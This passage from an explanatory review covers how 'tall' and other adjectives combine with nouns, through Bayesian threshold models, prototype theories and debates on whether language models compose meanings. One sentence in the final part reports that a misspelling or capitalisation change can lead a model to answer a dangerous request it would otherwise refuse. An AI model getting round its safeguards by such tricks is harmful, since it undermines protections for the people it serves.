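The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ sets how reliably the speaker picks the better option. Silence costs nothing and leaves the listener with P(h). In the third step, the actual listener, who knows neither the height nor the threshold, works backwards from the remark to both:

L₁(h, θ | "tall") ∝ S₁("tall" | h, θ) × P(h) × P(θ)

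Lassiter and Goodman make P(θ) flat, so before the remark the listener considers every threshold equally likely.

As a small example, suppose men come in four heights: 160 cm (probability 0.2), 170 cm (0.4), 180 cm (0.3) and 190 cm (0.1). The possible thresholds are 155, 165, 175 and 185 cm. Let λ be 4 and the cost be 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. With this cost, speaking is the better option only if it more than doubles the probability the listener assigns to the true height.

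If the threshold is 175 cm, four men in ten exceed it, so hearing "tall" raises the literal listener's probability that a man is 180 cm from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. For a man of that height, "tall" then scores (0.75 / 2)⁴ ≈ 0.0198 and silence scores 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the speaker says "tall" with probability 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.0081), or about 71%. The speaker's probability is the same for a man of 190 cm, because hearing "tall" multiplies the listener's probability of every height above the threshold by the same factor.

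| Threshold | Men above it | Chance that the speaker calls such a man "tall" | Probability of this threshold after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 cm | 100% | 6% | 11% |
| 165 cm | 80% | 13% | 19% |
| 175 cm | 40% | 71% | 52% |
| 185 cm | 10% | nearly 100% | 18% |

The last column multiplies the previous two and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The threshold of 175 cm scores highest because it balances how likely the remark is to be true with how much it is worth making. At 155 cm the remark would always be true but hardly worth making, and although it would be well worth making at 185 cm, it would rarely be true.

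The listener also learns about the man's height. The probabilities of the four heights change from 20, 40, 30 and 10% to 2, 14, 49 and 35%, and the expected height rises from 173 cm to about 182 cm. The model gives "tall" a blurred boundary, with the probability that the threshold lies below a man's height rising from 11% at 160 cm to 30% at 170 cm, 82% at 180 cm and 100% at 190 cm. For buildings, the rule that a tall thing exceeds a threshold would stay the same, but the listener would put a different spread of heights into the same three formulas and get a threshold in tens of metres.

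### Warm for winter

So far the listener has known the comparison class. Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman (2017), in *Warm (for winter)*, added it to the list of things to infer. If someone steps outside in winter and says "it's warm", the class c could be winter days or all the days of the year. With x as the temperature, the third step becomes:

L₁(x, c, θ | "warm") ∝ S₁("warm" | x, c, θ) × P(x | winter) × P(c) × P(θ)

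P(c) is the probability that people have that class in mind, which the researchers estimated from how often the class's name occurs in a large collection of web text. The listener knows that it is winter and so expects winter temperatures, whichever class the speaker means. This produces the preference for "warm for winter" described earlier, whereas "it's cold" could easily be true by the standards of the whole year. In summer the pattern should reverse. The model also predicts a general preference for the narrower class. Temperatures vary less within a season than over a year, so a remark relative to the season narrows down the temperature more.

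The researchers tested these predictions on 262 people, who read short scenes and chose between two paraphrases, such as "warm relative to other days in winter" and "warm relative to other days of the year". Other scenes were about the heights of gymnasts and basketball players, the prices of toasters and dishwashers, the weights of grapes and watermelons, and the lengths of videos. Participants preferred the narrower class overall (estimate 1.21, standard error 0.37). For categories at the low end of their scale, such as winter days and gymnasts, they chose the narrower class more often for "warm" and "tall" than for "cold" and "short" (1.41, standard error 0.15). For categories at the high end, the effect reversed (−2.5, standard error 0.19).

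The listener's reasoning about the speaker matters here. *Warm (for Winter)* (Tessler and Goodman, 2022), a larger study on the same subject, describes a simpler listener who looks only for the class that would make the remark most likely to be true. Told that a basketball player is tall, this listener compares the chance that a random basketball player is tall with the chance that a random person is. The first is higher, so the listener concludes that the speaker meant tall for a basketball player. The 2017 participants leaned towards tall for a person. The simpler listener goes wrong by treating the class the speaker has in mind as all that anyone knows about the man.

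### Where the starting assumptions come from

Even a flat P(θ) can decide the answer, because it can be flat over metres or over ratios, and nothing in the model justifies choosing one over the other. In the town with one tower, every threshold between 8 m and 200 m picks out the same single building. These thresholds are all equally useful to a speaker, so only P(θ) can give the listener a reason to favour one over another. If the threshold lies in that gap and every metre is equally likely, the new 40 m block has a one in six chance of counting as tall, since 32 of the 192 metres lie below it. If equal ratios are equally likely instead, the chance is one in two, because 40 is five times 8 and 200 is five times 40.

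Qing and Franke (2014), in *Meaning and Use of Gradable Adjectives*, treat the threshold as a convention that a community has settled on because it helps listeners, rather than something the listener works out afresh with each remark. They measure a threshold's efficiency as the average probability that a listener gives to the true height of a random member of the class, when speakers say "tall" of everyone above the threshold and nothing about the rest. For the four heights above, the efficiency is 0.30 at a threshold of 155 cm, 0.365 at 165 cm, 0.45 at 175 cm and 0.39 at 185 cm, so 175 cm is again the best threshold. The more efficient a threshold is, the more likely speakers are to use it. This gives a reason to expect some thresholds more than others, but it does not help with the 40 m block, because all the thresholds in the gap are equally efficient too.

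Qing and Franke estimated their model's settings from an experiment by Stephanie Solt and Nicole Gotzner (2012) and then predicted the results of their own version of it. Their 96 participants saw sets of 36 pictures and ticked those they would call big, dark, tall or full. The spread of sizes, shades or fullness differed in shape between sets. The predictions accounted for 96% of the variation in how often people ticked each degree of size, darkness or fullness, and for 94% with "tall" alone. But the predictions for "tall" fitted poorly in two of the four kinds of set, possibly because the new cartoon figures were less slender than the original ones. The spread of sizes in view was also not enough to explain when people used "tall". The model needed another setting for how readily people apply each adjective whatever the context, and the data were overwhelming evidence against a version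 without it.

Both models also depend on P(h), the spread of sizes people have in mind, which is hard to measure. Xiang and colleagues showed 97 people sets of five pictures, such as candles of different heights, and asked which was "the most likely", without using any adjective. They took each picture's share of the votes as its probability. When they instead asked people to rate every picture on a slider, the probabilities came out nearly equal, and with those as input both models failed to reproduce the differences between kinds of adjective. Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman didn't ask for probabilities. They asked 95 other people questions such as whether a winter day would be warm relative to other days of the year, and inferred the spreads from the answers to both experiments.

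### Full glasses and straight poles

Absolute adjectives such as "full" and "straight" are a harder test, because their thresholds hardly change with the comparison class. Lassiter and Goodman explain this without giving such words a special kind of meaning. Most poles are straight or nearly so, so P(h) for straightness is concentrated at the top of the scale. With a much lower threshold, almost every pole would count as straight, and calling one straight would be uninformative. The same reasoning therefore puts the threshold close to the maximum.

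Xiang and colleagues tested this with the probabilities from their picture votes. One set of participants ticked every picture that a sentence such as "It is tall" appropriately described. Another set read that a speaker had seen a candle and said it was tall, and guessed which of the five pictures showed it. Lassiter and Goodman's model accounted for 78% of the variation in the guesses but only 60% of the variation in the ticks. For relative adjectives such as "tall", it did better on the ticks (82%) than on the guesses (69%). Its weakness was in the ticks for words like "straight" and "full", where it accounted for 57% of the variation, compared with 94% in the guesses. People seldom ticked anything short of the maximum, whereas the model treated these words much like "tall". Qing and Franke's model did well on "straight" and "full" (83% of the variation in the ticks) but badly on words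 like "bent" and "spotted" (38%).

One remedy is to treat the threshold as a linguistic convention, fixed at the end of a closed scale as Kennedy and McNally proposed, and to use statistical reasoning only to infer what the speaker is trying to convey. Xiang and colleagues, including Kennedy, tried a version of this by calculating thresholds from the ticks and combining them with Qing and Franke's model. The combined model predicted the guesses about as well as the original for "straight" and "tall", but less well for "bent". A fixed convention does not explain everything either, because the thresholds were stricter for abstract shapes, such as a coloured line, than for everyday objects. This suggests that people's experience of what things are usually like affects even absolute adjectives.

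### What the speaker wants

A procedure that uses only the spread of sizes must return the same threshold whenever it is given the same group of 14-year-olds, but the coach and the teacher in Delia Graff Fara's example may need different thresholds because their purposes differ.

A statistical model can account for purposes by changing how it scores remarks. Both models score a remark by how well it helps the listener identify the exact height. Suppose instead that the teacher only needs to know whether a pupil can reach a shelf, which takes a height of 180 cm. With the four heights used earlier, a threshold of 175 cm separates the pupils who can reach it from those who can't. If reaching the shelf took a height of 190 cm, the best threshold would be 185 cm, even though the spread of heights would be the same.

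Remarks that express surprise require a different change to P(h). Someone who visits a friend after a long absence may exclaim "Benny is tall!" about a child who is still small for his age but has grown more than the visitor expected. The remark is true relative to the range of heights the visitor had thought likely for Benny, but not relative to any spread of children's heights. P(h) would therefore have to represent the visitor's expectations about Benny's height.

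## Combining concepts by reshaping a typical picture of the noun

A threshold separates tall buildings from other buildings, but a person who hears "tall building" probably also expects lifts, offices and a view from the top. Psychologists have mostly started from expectations like these. In their view, "building" brings to mind a prototype, a summary of what buildings are typically like, and "tall" changes it. The result is a new prototype, which makes some tall buildings better examples than others.

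### What "red" does to "apple"

*Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) presents the most explicit version of this view, the selective modification model. The model is meant to cover both familiar phrases, such as "red apple", and unfamiliar ones, such as "striped apple".

In the model, a prototype consists of attributes, such as colour and shape, and each attribute has several possible values, such as red and green. Each value has a number of "votes" representing its salience. Red has more votes than green in the prototype of an apple because people see more red apples and the red is easy to notice. Each attribute also has a weight, its diagnosticity, which measures how well it distinguishes apples from things people might confuse them with, such as oranges.

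The next table gives Smith and colleagues' illustrative numbers. Its last two columns describe two actual apples, which have votes but no weights.

| Attribute | "Apple" | "Red apple" | An actual red apple | An actual brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | weight 1: red 25, green 5 | weight 2: red 30 | red 30 | brown 30 |
| Shape | weight 0.5: round 15, cylindrical 5 | the same | round 20 | round 20 |
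| Texture | weight 0.25: smooth 25, rough 5 | the same | smooth 30 | smooth 30 |

"Red" selects the colour attribute, moves all its votes to red and doubles its weight. The factor of two is arbitrary, but the weight should increase because "red apple" contrasts with "green apple", which differs only in colour, whereas "apple" contrasts with "orange", which differs in other ways too.

To predict how typical an actual apple is, the model measures its similarity to the prototype with a rule that Amos Tversky proposed in 1977. The contrast rule adds up what two things share and subtracts what is distinctive of each:

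Sim(P, I) = a × f(P ∩ I) − b × f(P − I) − c × f(I − P)

P is the prototype and I is the instance, here an actual apple. P ∩ I is the set of votes they share, P − I is the set that only the prototype has, and I − P is the set that only the instance has. The function f multiplies the votes on each attribute by that attribute's weight, and a, b and c set how much each of these three sets counts.

We can compare the actual red apple with the prototype of "apple" by setting a, b and c to 1. The two share 25 votes for red. The prototype has 5 votes for green that the apple lacks, and the apple has 5 extra votes for red, so colour contributes 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15. Shape contributes 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) = 2.5 and texture 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 3.75, for a total of about 21. The same calculation gives the other scores.

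| | As an "apple" | As a "red apple" | As a "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| The brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

These scores reproduce three results from earlier experiments. People find a red apple more typical of "red apple" than of "apple". The gain is larger when a brown apple is judged as a "brown apple" instead of an "apple"; here the score rises by 120 points, compared with 45 for the red apple. People also find a brown apple an even worse example of "red apple" than of "apple".

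Adverbs multiply the votes on the value the adjective selects. "Very" multiplies them by more than 1, "slightly" by a number between 0 and 1, and "non-" by zero or less. If "very" doubles the votes, the prototype of "very red apple" has 60 votes for red. The actual red apple matches 30 of them and leaves 30 unmatched, so its colour contributes 2 × (30 − 30) = 0, compared with 60 for "red apple". A redder apple would score higher on "very red apple".

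### Testing the model on fruit and vegetables

Smith and colleagues then replaced these invented numbers with data. They asked 60 students to list the properties of fruits or vegetables, with 90 seconds for each item. Each property got one vote for every student who mentioned it. They averaged the votes over 15 fruits to get the prototype of "fruit", and weighted each attribute by how well it separated fruits from vegetables. Another 30 students rated, from 0 to 10, how good an example each item was of categories such as "red fruit" and "long vegetable".

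The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at an average of 0.88 for the four vegetable phrases, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.91 for "red fruit" and 0.92 for "round fruit", but the model failed on "white fruit" and "long fruit". Smith and colleagues blamed their choice of fruits, because 11 of the 15 scored below 2 as examples of these categories, which left little variation to predict. Two further studies used only "red" and "round", and the correlations for the phrases averaged 0.94 and 0.81. In those studies, the ratings for a phrase depended on how well an item fitted both the noun and the adjective.

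Adding adverbs made the predictions worse. In ratings from 90 more students, the average correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.76 with one adverb and about 0.56 with two. Predictions were good for "very", though its estimated multiplier was 3.63 for fruit and only 1.04, or almost no effect, for vegetables. They were poorest for "very slightly". The increase in an attribute's weight also varied widely, from a factor of 2.7 to 39. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that the weight increases than of how much it increases.

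Some of the errors resemble the dispute about the greengrocer's watermelon. Watermelon scored 5.44 as a "red fruit", although no one chose red as its outside colour. The best examples of "white fruit" were coconut, apple and pear, which are white only on the inside. The instructions asked about outside colour, but people apparently considered the flesh as well. Nothing in the model determines whether "red" should apply to the inside or the outside of a fruit.

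### Applying the model to "tall building"

Smith and colleagues suggested treating "high-calorie foods" by moving all the votes on the calorie attribute to the high end. They did not discuss "tall", but by analogy it would select the height attribute of "building" or "man", move its votes to the high end and increase its weight. Since the two prototypes cover different ranges of height, the same edit would produce a tall man of perhaps two metres and a tall building of many storeys.

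The difficulty is choosing values for the height attribute. If they are "low", "medium" and "tall", the model assumes that buildings are already sorted by height, which is what it should explain. If they are heights in metres, "tall" is not among them, and the model needs a rule for distributing the votes. If all the votes went to 60 metres, a 300-metre tower would fit "tall building" no better than a 3-metre hut, because the contrast rule treats votes as either matching or not. Spreading the votes over all heights above a threshold would solve this, but the threshold would have to come from outside the model. "Red" does not raise the same problem because red is already one of the values in the prototype of an apple.

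The model also gives a score but doesn't specify how high it must be for something to count as a tall building. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, suggests that people apply a threshold to similarity itself, and that this threshold varies somewhat between people and occasions. This variation blurs the edges of categories, but the threshold is now on a scale of similarity instead of height.

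Smith and colleagues acknowledged a related problem with "round". An object whose shape is halfway between a block and a ball, and which is equally typical of both, seems a better example of "round block" than of "round ball", because it is round for a block but not for a ball. The model moves all the shape votes to "round" in both cases, so it gives the object the same score for each phrase if the two nouns have equal numbers of shape votes. Similarly, something 2.5 metres high that could pass for a floor lamp or a street lamp would be a tall floor lamp but a short street lamp.

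To fix this, Smith and colleagues suggest leaving some votes where they were, so that "round block" keeps a few for "square". The halfway object then matches "round block" better. This version predicts that the best example of a round block is not perfectly round, which they left for others to test. For "tall", it would make the typical tall building closer in height to ordinary buildings, but how much closer would be another number to estimate.

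### Wooden spoons and grey clouds

Changing one attribute often changes others. Medin and Shoben (1988) reported in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* that people rated small spoons as more typical than large ones (7.58 versus 5.42 on average), but large wooden spoons as more typical than small wooden ones (7.25 versus 2.33). This is presumably because people stir food with wooden spoons and eat with metal ones.

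The selective modification model cannot produce this reversal. "Wooden" changes the votes for material but not the votes for size, so whichever size is more typical of spoons should also be more typical of wooden spoons. Medin and Shoben collected ratings from 25 students for 20 nouns, including "boat", "dog" and "shirt", and this rule failed for 19 of the nouns. They also derived six predictions of this kind for each noun. The ratings contradicted 63% of these predictions, whereas random ratings would have contradicted 50%.

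Smith and colleagues' possible explanation was that people remembered actual wooden spoons, which are familiar, instead of building a prototype from the two words. They also suggested that their model might describe a fast first step, with slower reasoning making further changes. Medin and Shoben agreed that people could work out what wooden spoons are like by thinking of examples, but doubted that people store all such connections in advance. The size of a bird, for instance, is connected with its colour, its feet, its eggs and whether it sings or migrates.

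An adjective can also have different side effects with different nouns. Large tropical fish tend to be more aggressive than small ones and to dig more, and the link between size and digging seems specific to them. Larger animals often live longer, but larger dogs have shorter lives than small ones. So "large" can't come with a fixed list of changes that apply to every noun. The same must be true of "tall", since some of the changes it makes to "building", such as making lifts likely, don't apply to "man".

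In a second experiment, Medin and Shoben found that nouns affect how similar two adjectives seem. They gave 46 students sets of three phrases and asked which two were most alike. For white, grey and black hair, 73% chose white and grey. For clouds, 57% chose grey and black. Medin and Shoben suggest that this is because white and grey hair both come with age, while grey and black clouds both suggest a storm. Only about 15 people judged each noun, and the majority for clouds was small, but the general pattern was reliable. In 13 of 16 sets of adjectives, changing the noun shifted the choices by at least 20 percentage points. Changing the weights of attributes could account for some of these results. For example, gold is closer to brass in colour, which matters for railings, and closer to silver in value, which matters for coins. Hair and clouds are harder to explain that way, because white,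 grey and black differ mainly in colour.

The third experiment separated how common a property is from how much it matters. Most people picture almost all bananas and boomerangs as curved. But when 14 people rated examples on a scale from 0 to 10, a straight banana averaged 3.79 as a banana, while a straight boomerang averaged only 1.14 as a boomerang. A square cantaloupe scored 2.36, and a square basketball 0.21. Medin and Shoben included only adjective-noun pairs that nearly everyone in another group said never or almost never occur, so frequency could not explain the difference. The likely reason is that people think a boomerang returns because of its shape, but don't think a banana's shape matters much. A list of attributes with votes does not contain this kind of causal knowledge.

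### Properties that appear and disappear

Some properties of a combined concept belong to neither part alone. Hampton asked separate groups to list the properties of pets, of birds, and of pets that are also birds, and had other participants rate how important each property was. Pet birds lost "cuddly" from pets and "fly south in winter" from birds, and gained the emergent properties "live in cages" and "talk". Still, across several pairs of categories, a property's importance for the two parts strongly predicted its importance for the combination. The correlation was around 0.8, close to the limit that the reliability of the ratings allowed.

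People may remember the cages because they have seen pet birds, but this explanation is less plausible for unfamiliar phrases. Del Pinal, in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, describes a study by Johnson and Keil (2000) in which people listed features of things such as an "arctic bicycle". One feature they listed was spiked tyres, which other participants had not given as typical of either "arctic" or "bicycle". Most of the features that ranked as typical of the new phrases were emergent in this way. People seem to imagine riding a bicycle in the Arctic and infer what it would need. Researchers have since tested whether language models make similar inferences.

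Hampton explains the predictable part with his composite prototype model, which pools the features of both concepts, removes those that conflict and adds new ones from general knowledge. Selective modification instead starts with the noun and uses the adjective to alter one of its attributes.

Pooling also explains why people sometimes put something in a combined category even though they leave it out of one of the two original categories. Hampton asked 36 people whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, the same people judged whether each was a sport that is also a game, or a game that is also a sport. They accepted 54% of the activities that they had earlier called sports but not games, and 25% of those that they had called games but not sports. If the combined category were the overlap of two sets, they should have rejected all of these. Random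 changes of mind do not fully explain the result, because people rejected only 11% of the activities that they had put in both sets.

Pooling could produce this result because a strong match to one concept can make up for a weak match to the other. Suppose an activity needs two out of three features to be a sport, two out of three to be a game, and four out of six to be both. An activity with all three features of a sport and one feature of a game is then not a game, but it still has the four features needed to be both.

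On this account, a man of borderline height should also be easier to call "bald and tall" the balder he is. Hampton tested the idea with cartoon faces. When a face was clearly adult but only borderline happy, how typical an adult it looked affected whether people accepted it as a "happy adult". No rule that gives each word its own threshold would predict this, because looking more like an adult doesn't make a face happier. If the same effect occurs with "tall building", a typical building such as a tower block might count as tall at a slightly lower height than a silo. The face experiment suggests this is possible but doesn't show how large the effect would be for height.

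### Ravens and jungle ravens

People are less willing to say that jungle ravens are black than that ravens are black, though they should be equally willing if a modifier changes only one attribute. Connolly, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and colleagues reported this "modifier effect" in 2007. Jönsson and Hampton (2011), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, found it again with 29 students, who rated how likely statements were to be true on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives average ratings over 40 sets of statements, with one set as an example.

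| Type of statement | Example | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Typical modifier | Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Atypical modifier | Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Two atypical modifiers | Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

Connolly and colleagues concluded that people do not assume by default that the noun's typical properties carry over to the phrase. Jönsson and Hampton disagreed, partly because properties that scored higher for the plain noun also tended to score higher when the noun had an atypical modifier, with a correlation of about 0.4.

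To test this more directly, they showed 40 other students both statements side by side. The students called the two equally likely in at least 60% of cases, whatever the modifier. When the modifier was a single atypical word and students preferred one statement, they chose the plain version 95% of the time. The lower averages in the first experiment therefore seem to come from a minority of judgments in which something made people doubt the modified statement.

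Jönsson and Hampton asked people to explain their choices. When people had preferred the plain statement, 45% of their explanations were about what is worth saying. For example, there is no point in saying that *flightless* penguins live in cold climates, because all penguins are flightless. This reason is compatible with both statements being true, as some participants noticed. Another 19% of the explanations drew on knowledge about the world, such as that edible catfish have probably lost their whiskers by the time anyone eats them. A further 14% expressed uncertainty, such as that doves are generally white but Brazil might have black ones.

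Neither selective modification nor Hampton's own model explains why atypical modifiers have a larger effect. In selective modification, increasing the weight of colour leaves the other attributes with a smaller share of the total, which might make people less confident about them. But the loss would be the same for "red apple" and "blue apple". Jönsson and Hampton suggest that people may trust a property less when the modified thing is less like the original or less familiar. They also mention later work in which, when no context supported the phrase, the modifier lowered confidence in "jungle ravens are birds" as much as in "jungle ravens are black". All ravens are birds, so part of the doubt may be about whether jungle ravens are ravens at all, just as poison ivy is not ivy.

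### Pet fish

A goldfish is a very typical pet fish, but it is not a typical pet, like a cat or dog, or a typical fish, like a cod or trout. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised this kind of case in 1981, using a guppy, before they worked on the selective modification model. Fodor and Ernest Lepore made it part of a general argument that concepts can't be prototypes. On their view, people can understand any number of new phrases only if concepts are compositional, but the prototype of "pet fish" does not follow from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

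Fodor proposes instead that the concept of an apple is a mental symbol without parts, which stands for the class of apples. The words "blue apple" guarantee only that the thing is blue, that it is an apple, and whatever follows logically from these two facts. Ideas about its taste or shape come from general knowledge after the words have combined.

Del Pinal points out that a compositional rule for prototypes is possible despite the objection, since selective modification is one. The new prototype contains only material from the adjective and the noun, and the same procedure applies to every phrase of that type. The rule therefore allows for both productivity and systematicity. But a rule of this kind seems to give the wrong result when people's actual prototype has emergent properties, such as living in a tank.

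Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, replied that many of Osherson and Smith's problems came from fuzzy logic, which Osherson and Smith had assumed prototype theorists would use. In the usual version of fuzzy logic, a thing's degree of membership in a combined category is the smaller of its degrees of membership in the two parts. A borderline man who is tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5 is therefore "tall and not tall" to degree 0.5, although that is a contradiction. Kamp and Partee instead used supervaluations, a method that considers every acceptable way of drawing the line between tall and not tall. No such line makes the man both tall and not tall, so the contradiction is false.

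This solves the logical problem but does not make a goldfish a typical pet fish, because the share of acceptable lines that make something both a pet and a fish can never be larger than the share that make it a fish. The distinction between typicality and membership is more useful here, and Hampton and Jönsson cite Kamp and Partee among others for it. A goldfish is definitely a pet, a fish and a pet fish, so the extensions combine by simple overlap and only the typicality is surprising. In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore nevertheless insist that the original objection was right. Kamp and Partee had hoped that prototypes would compose together with other properties of concepts, and had treated the failures as relatively exotic. But pet fish and wooden spoons are ordinary, which favours Fodor and Lepore on this point.

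According to Del Pinal, Jesse Prinz lets general beliefs into the process from the start. People who know something about pet fish use that knowledge to interpret the phrase. Those with no relevant beliefs can fall back on combining the prototypes by a strict rule. This explains how people can understand a new phrase and why familiar phrases have properties that their parts lack. Del Pinal objects that if any belief can affect any combination, understanding a sentence would take a great deal of work, and phrases could acquire meanings that nobody gives them.

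Hampton also questions whether people's judgments have the logical structure that the objection requires. The answers about sports and games did not follow the rule for overlapping sets, so a theory that builds in this rule must explain them some other way. Hampton and Jönsson accept that their approach assumes that concepts are not compositional. Its main success is in predicting mistakes of this kind, but it does not specify which new properties general knowledge adds, and this is its weakness. A defender of Fodor can say that general knowledge adds these properties only after meanings have been strictly combined, and Jönsson and Hampton grant that such a theory fits all their results on the modifier effect. They object that it only postpones the problem, since the later stage would still have to explain the regularities.

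Del Pinal keeps a strict rule for combining concepts but makes the stored concepts richer. On this account, context selects from what people have already stored with a word, and the rule combines what was selected. People remember many things about books, for example, including their weight and their contents. Someone shipping books thinks of their weight, while someone choosing which to review thinks of their contents. Experiments support the selection step. In Roth and Shoben (1983), a sentence about milking an animal made "cow" and "goat" easier to process than "horse" and "mule", and a sentence about riding one had the opposite effect.

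The account works best when the extra property is plausibly part of what people know about one of the words. They may already associate tanks with some fish, and "pet" could make that association more prominent. It is less clear that they already associate spiked tyres with either "arctic" or "bicycle". But in Del Pinal's account, people can use general beliefs to revise a prototype once the words have combined, so they could add the tyres at that point. He also lists "small" and "heavy" among the words whose meaning has a gap for context to fill. If "tall" belongs with them, context could set the height at which a building counts as tall, while the prototype of a building would supply the other typical features.

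## Three views of what a language model does with "tall building"

All of these accounts assume that people who hear "tall building" combine what they know about "tall" with what they know about buildings. A language model might not need to, because people write about tall buildings so often that it could give sensible answers by repeating what they wrote. There are three main views of what models do. On the recall view, they reproduce which words go together without combining meanings. On the composition view, learning to predict text forces a model to learn how meanings combine. On the missing-sizes view, models do combine meanings but lack the knowledge of real sizes that "tall" requires.

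### Learning from a phrase book

The recall view goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the neural networks of the time could not explain human thought. A neural network consists of many simple units whose connections change with training. Today's language models are much larger networks of this general kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from the book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is separate. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and anyone who can think the first thought can think the second. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a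 different arrangement. But in the networks they have in mind, the unit for one thought shares no parts with the unit for the other, so a network could easily have one without the other. They conclude that the mind is not such a network, though one might be the hardware for a system whose thoughts do have parts.

The argument also requires a word to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Intersective phrases such as "brown cow" fit this requirement well. "Good" doesn't seem to fit it, because a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves people refreshed. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the meaning of "good" leaves open which interest people take in the thing. We therefore know that a good flurg satisfies the relevant interest in flurgs, even if we don't know what flurgs are. Similarly, we know that a tall flurg is higher than the threshold for flurgs, but we couldn't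 give that threshold in centimetres. According to the missing-sizes view, models are in this position with real nouns.

The argument shows only that the design of such a network does not guarantee systematic behaviour. It leaves open whether training could make a network systematic.

### Lake and Murphy's objections

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) applied the criticism to models that learn from text, arguing that the models' representations of words depend too much on patterns in text and too little on knowledge of the world. People can understand a new phrase, such as "apartment dog" or "cactus pig", by using what they know to decide which features to change. A theory of word meaning has to account for this ability, and Lake and Murphy doubted that the models of 2020 had it.

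Part of their evidence came from Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger (2020). Models had seemed good at judging which phrases have similar meanings, but a model can do this without combining the meanings of the words, because phrases made of similar words usually have similar meanings. When Yu and Ettinger removed this cue, the models did much worse.

Lake and Murphy also ran their own test on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They took 15 phrases with emergent properties from Murphy's 1988 study. For example, people think of empty stores as losing money, though stores and empty things typically don't. Lake and Murphy compared GPT-2's probability for "lose money" after "Empty stores", "Crowded stores", "Stores", "Regular stores" and "Empty things". The phrase that people had chosen came first for only 7 of the 15 properties, and adding a sentence of context did not raise the total. GPT-2 gave "are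 rusty" a higher probability after "new saws" than after "ancient saws".

Choosing at random among five options would give 3 correct answers on average, so GPT-2 was not simply guessing. For instance, it correctly matched "seat only 2 people" with small couches. But Lake and Murphy did not consider the test conclusive. They pointed out that GPT-2 could get "Green bicycles are painted green" right just by repeating a word, and that its training text probably contained many of the phrases.

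### Learning how meanings combine from text

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists, so the phrase cannot get its meaning from an object in the world. They understand it because they know how aphids, accordions and sizes are related. Text contains clues to such relations because people used their concepts to produce it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these relations from text to inferring the theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements.

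This is an argument that prediction could teach a model how meanings combine. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Piantadosi and Hill see promising but partial evidence that it does. They accept much of Lake and Murphy's list of what models still needed, including more robust compositionality. They also don't deny that reference to real things is part of the meaning of some words.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, objects to judging models by right and wrong answers alone. She distinguishes performance from competence, since a model may have the necessary structure inside it and still fail a test. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2023), in *Adjective Scale Probe*, describe a possible example, a model that handled new adjectives well only after training on part of their test. For Pavlick, a model that composes must use the same representations of "Jo", "loves"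 and "Sam" in "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", and combine them in the same way. By that standard, it would have to use one representation of "tall" with both "man" and "building". She thought networks could learn such structure, but described this as a minority opinion among those working most closely on the question.

Lake's and Pavlick's views have since moved closer together. They both co-wrote *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which describes the remaining gap in compositionality between networks and people as "smaller than ever before". One reason is that models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. However, a misspelling or a change of capitals can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise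 refuse. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the composition view its most explicit recent form. It proposes that a model's vectors implicitly pair each word with a role, such as the subject of the sentence, and that the model has a general way of forming these pairs.

In a newer, subtler version of the recall view, models extend what they remember by analogy. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, give the example of "counterfeit scarf". People who know that counterfeit watches and purses still count as watches and purses can infer that a counterfeit scarf probably counts as a scarf, without combining "counterfeit" with "scarf". Ross and colleagues concluded that analogy explains many such judgments but not all of them, in people or in models. *Derivational Morphology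 Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) favoured analogy over rules, but for a different task: how an older model, GPT-J, turns adjectives into nouns.

Recent evidence also supports Lake and Murphy's point about emergent properties. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) reports that models up to OpenAI's o1 struggled to invent phrases with a given emergent property, often choosing a word that already had the property. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

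### Combining meanings without knowing the sizes

A model could combine "tall" and "teapot" correctly and still lack information about how high a tall teapot is. People rarely write down the height of an ordinary teapot, because their readers already know roughly what it is. This is an example of reporting bias, the gap between how often things occur and how often people write about them.

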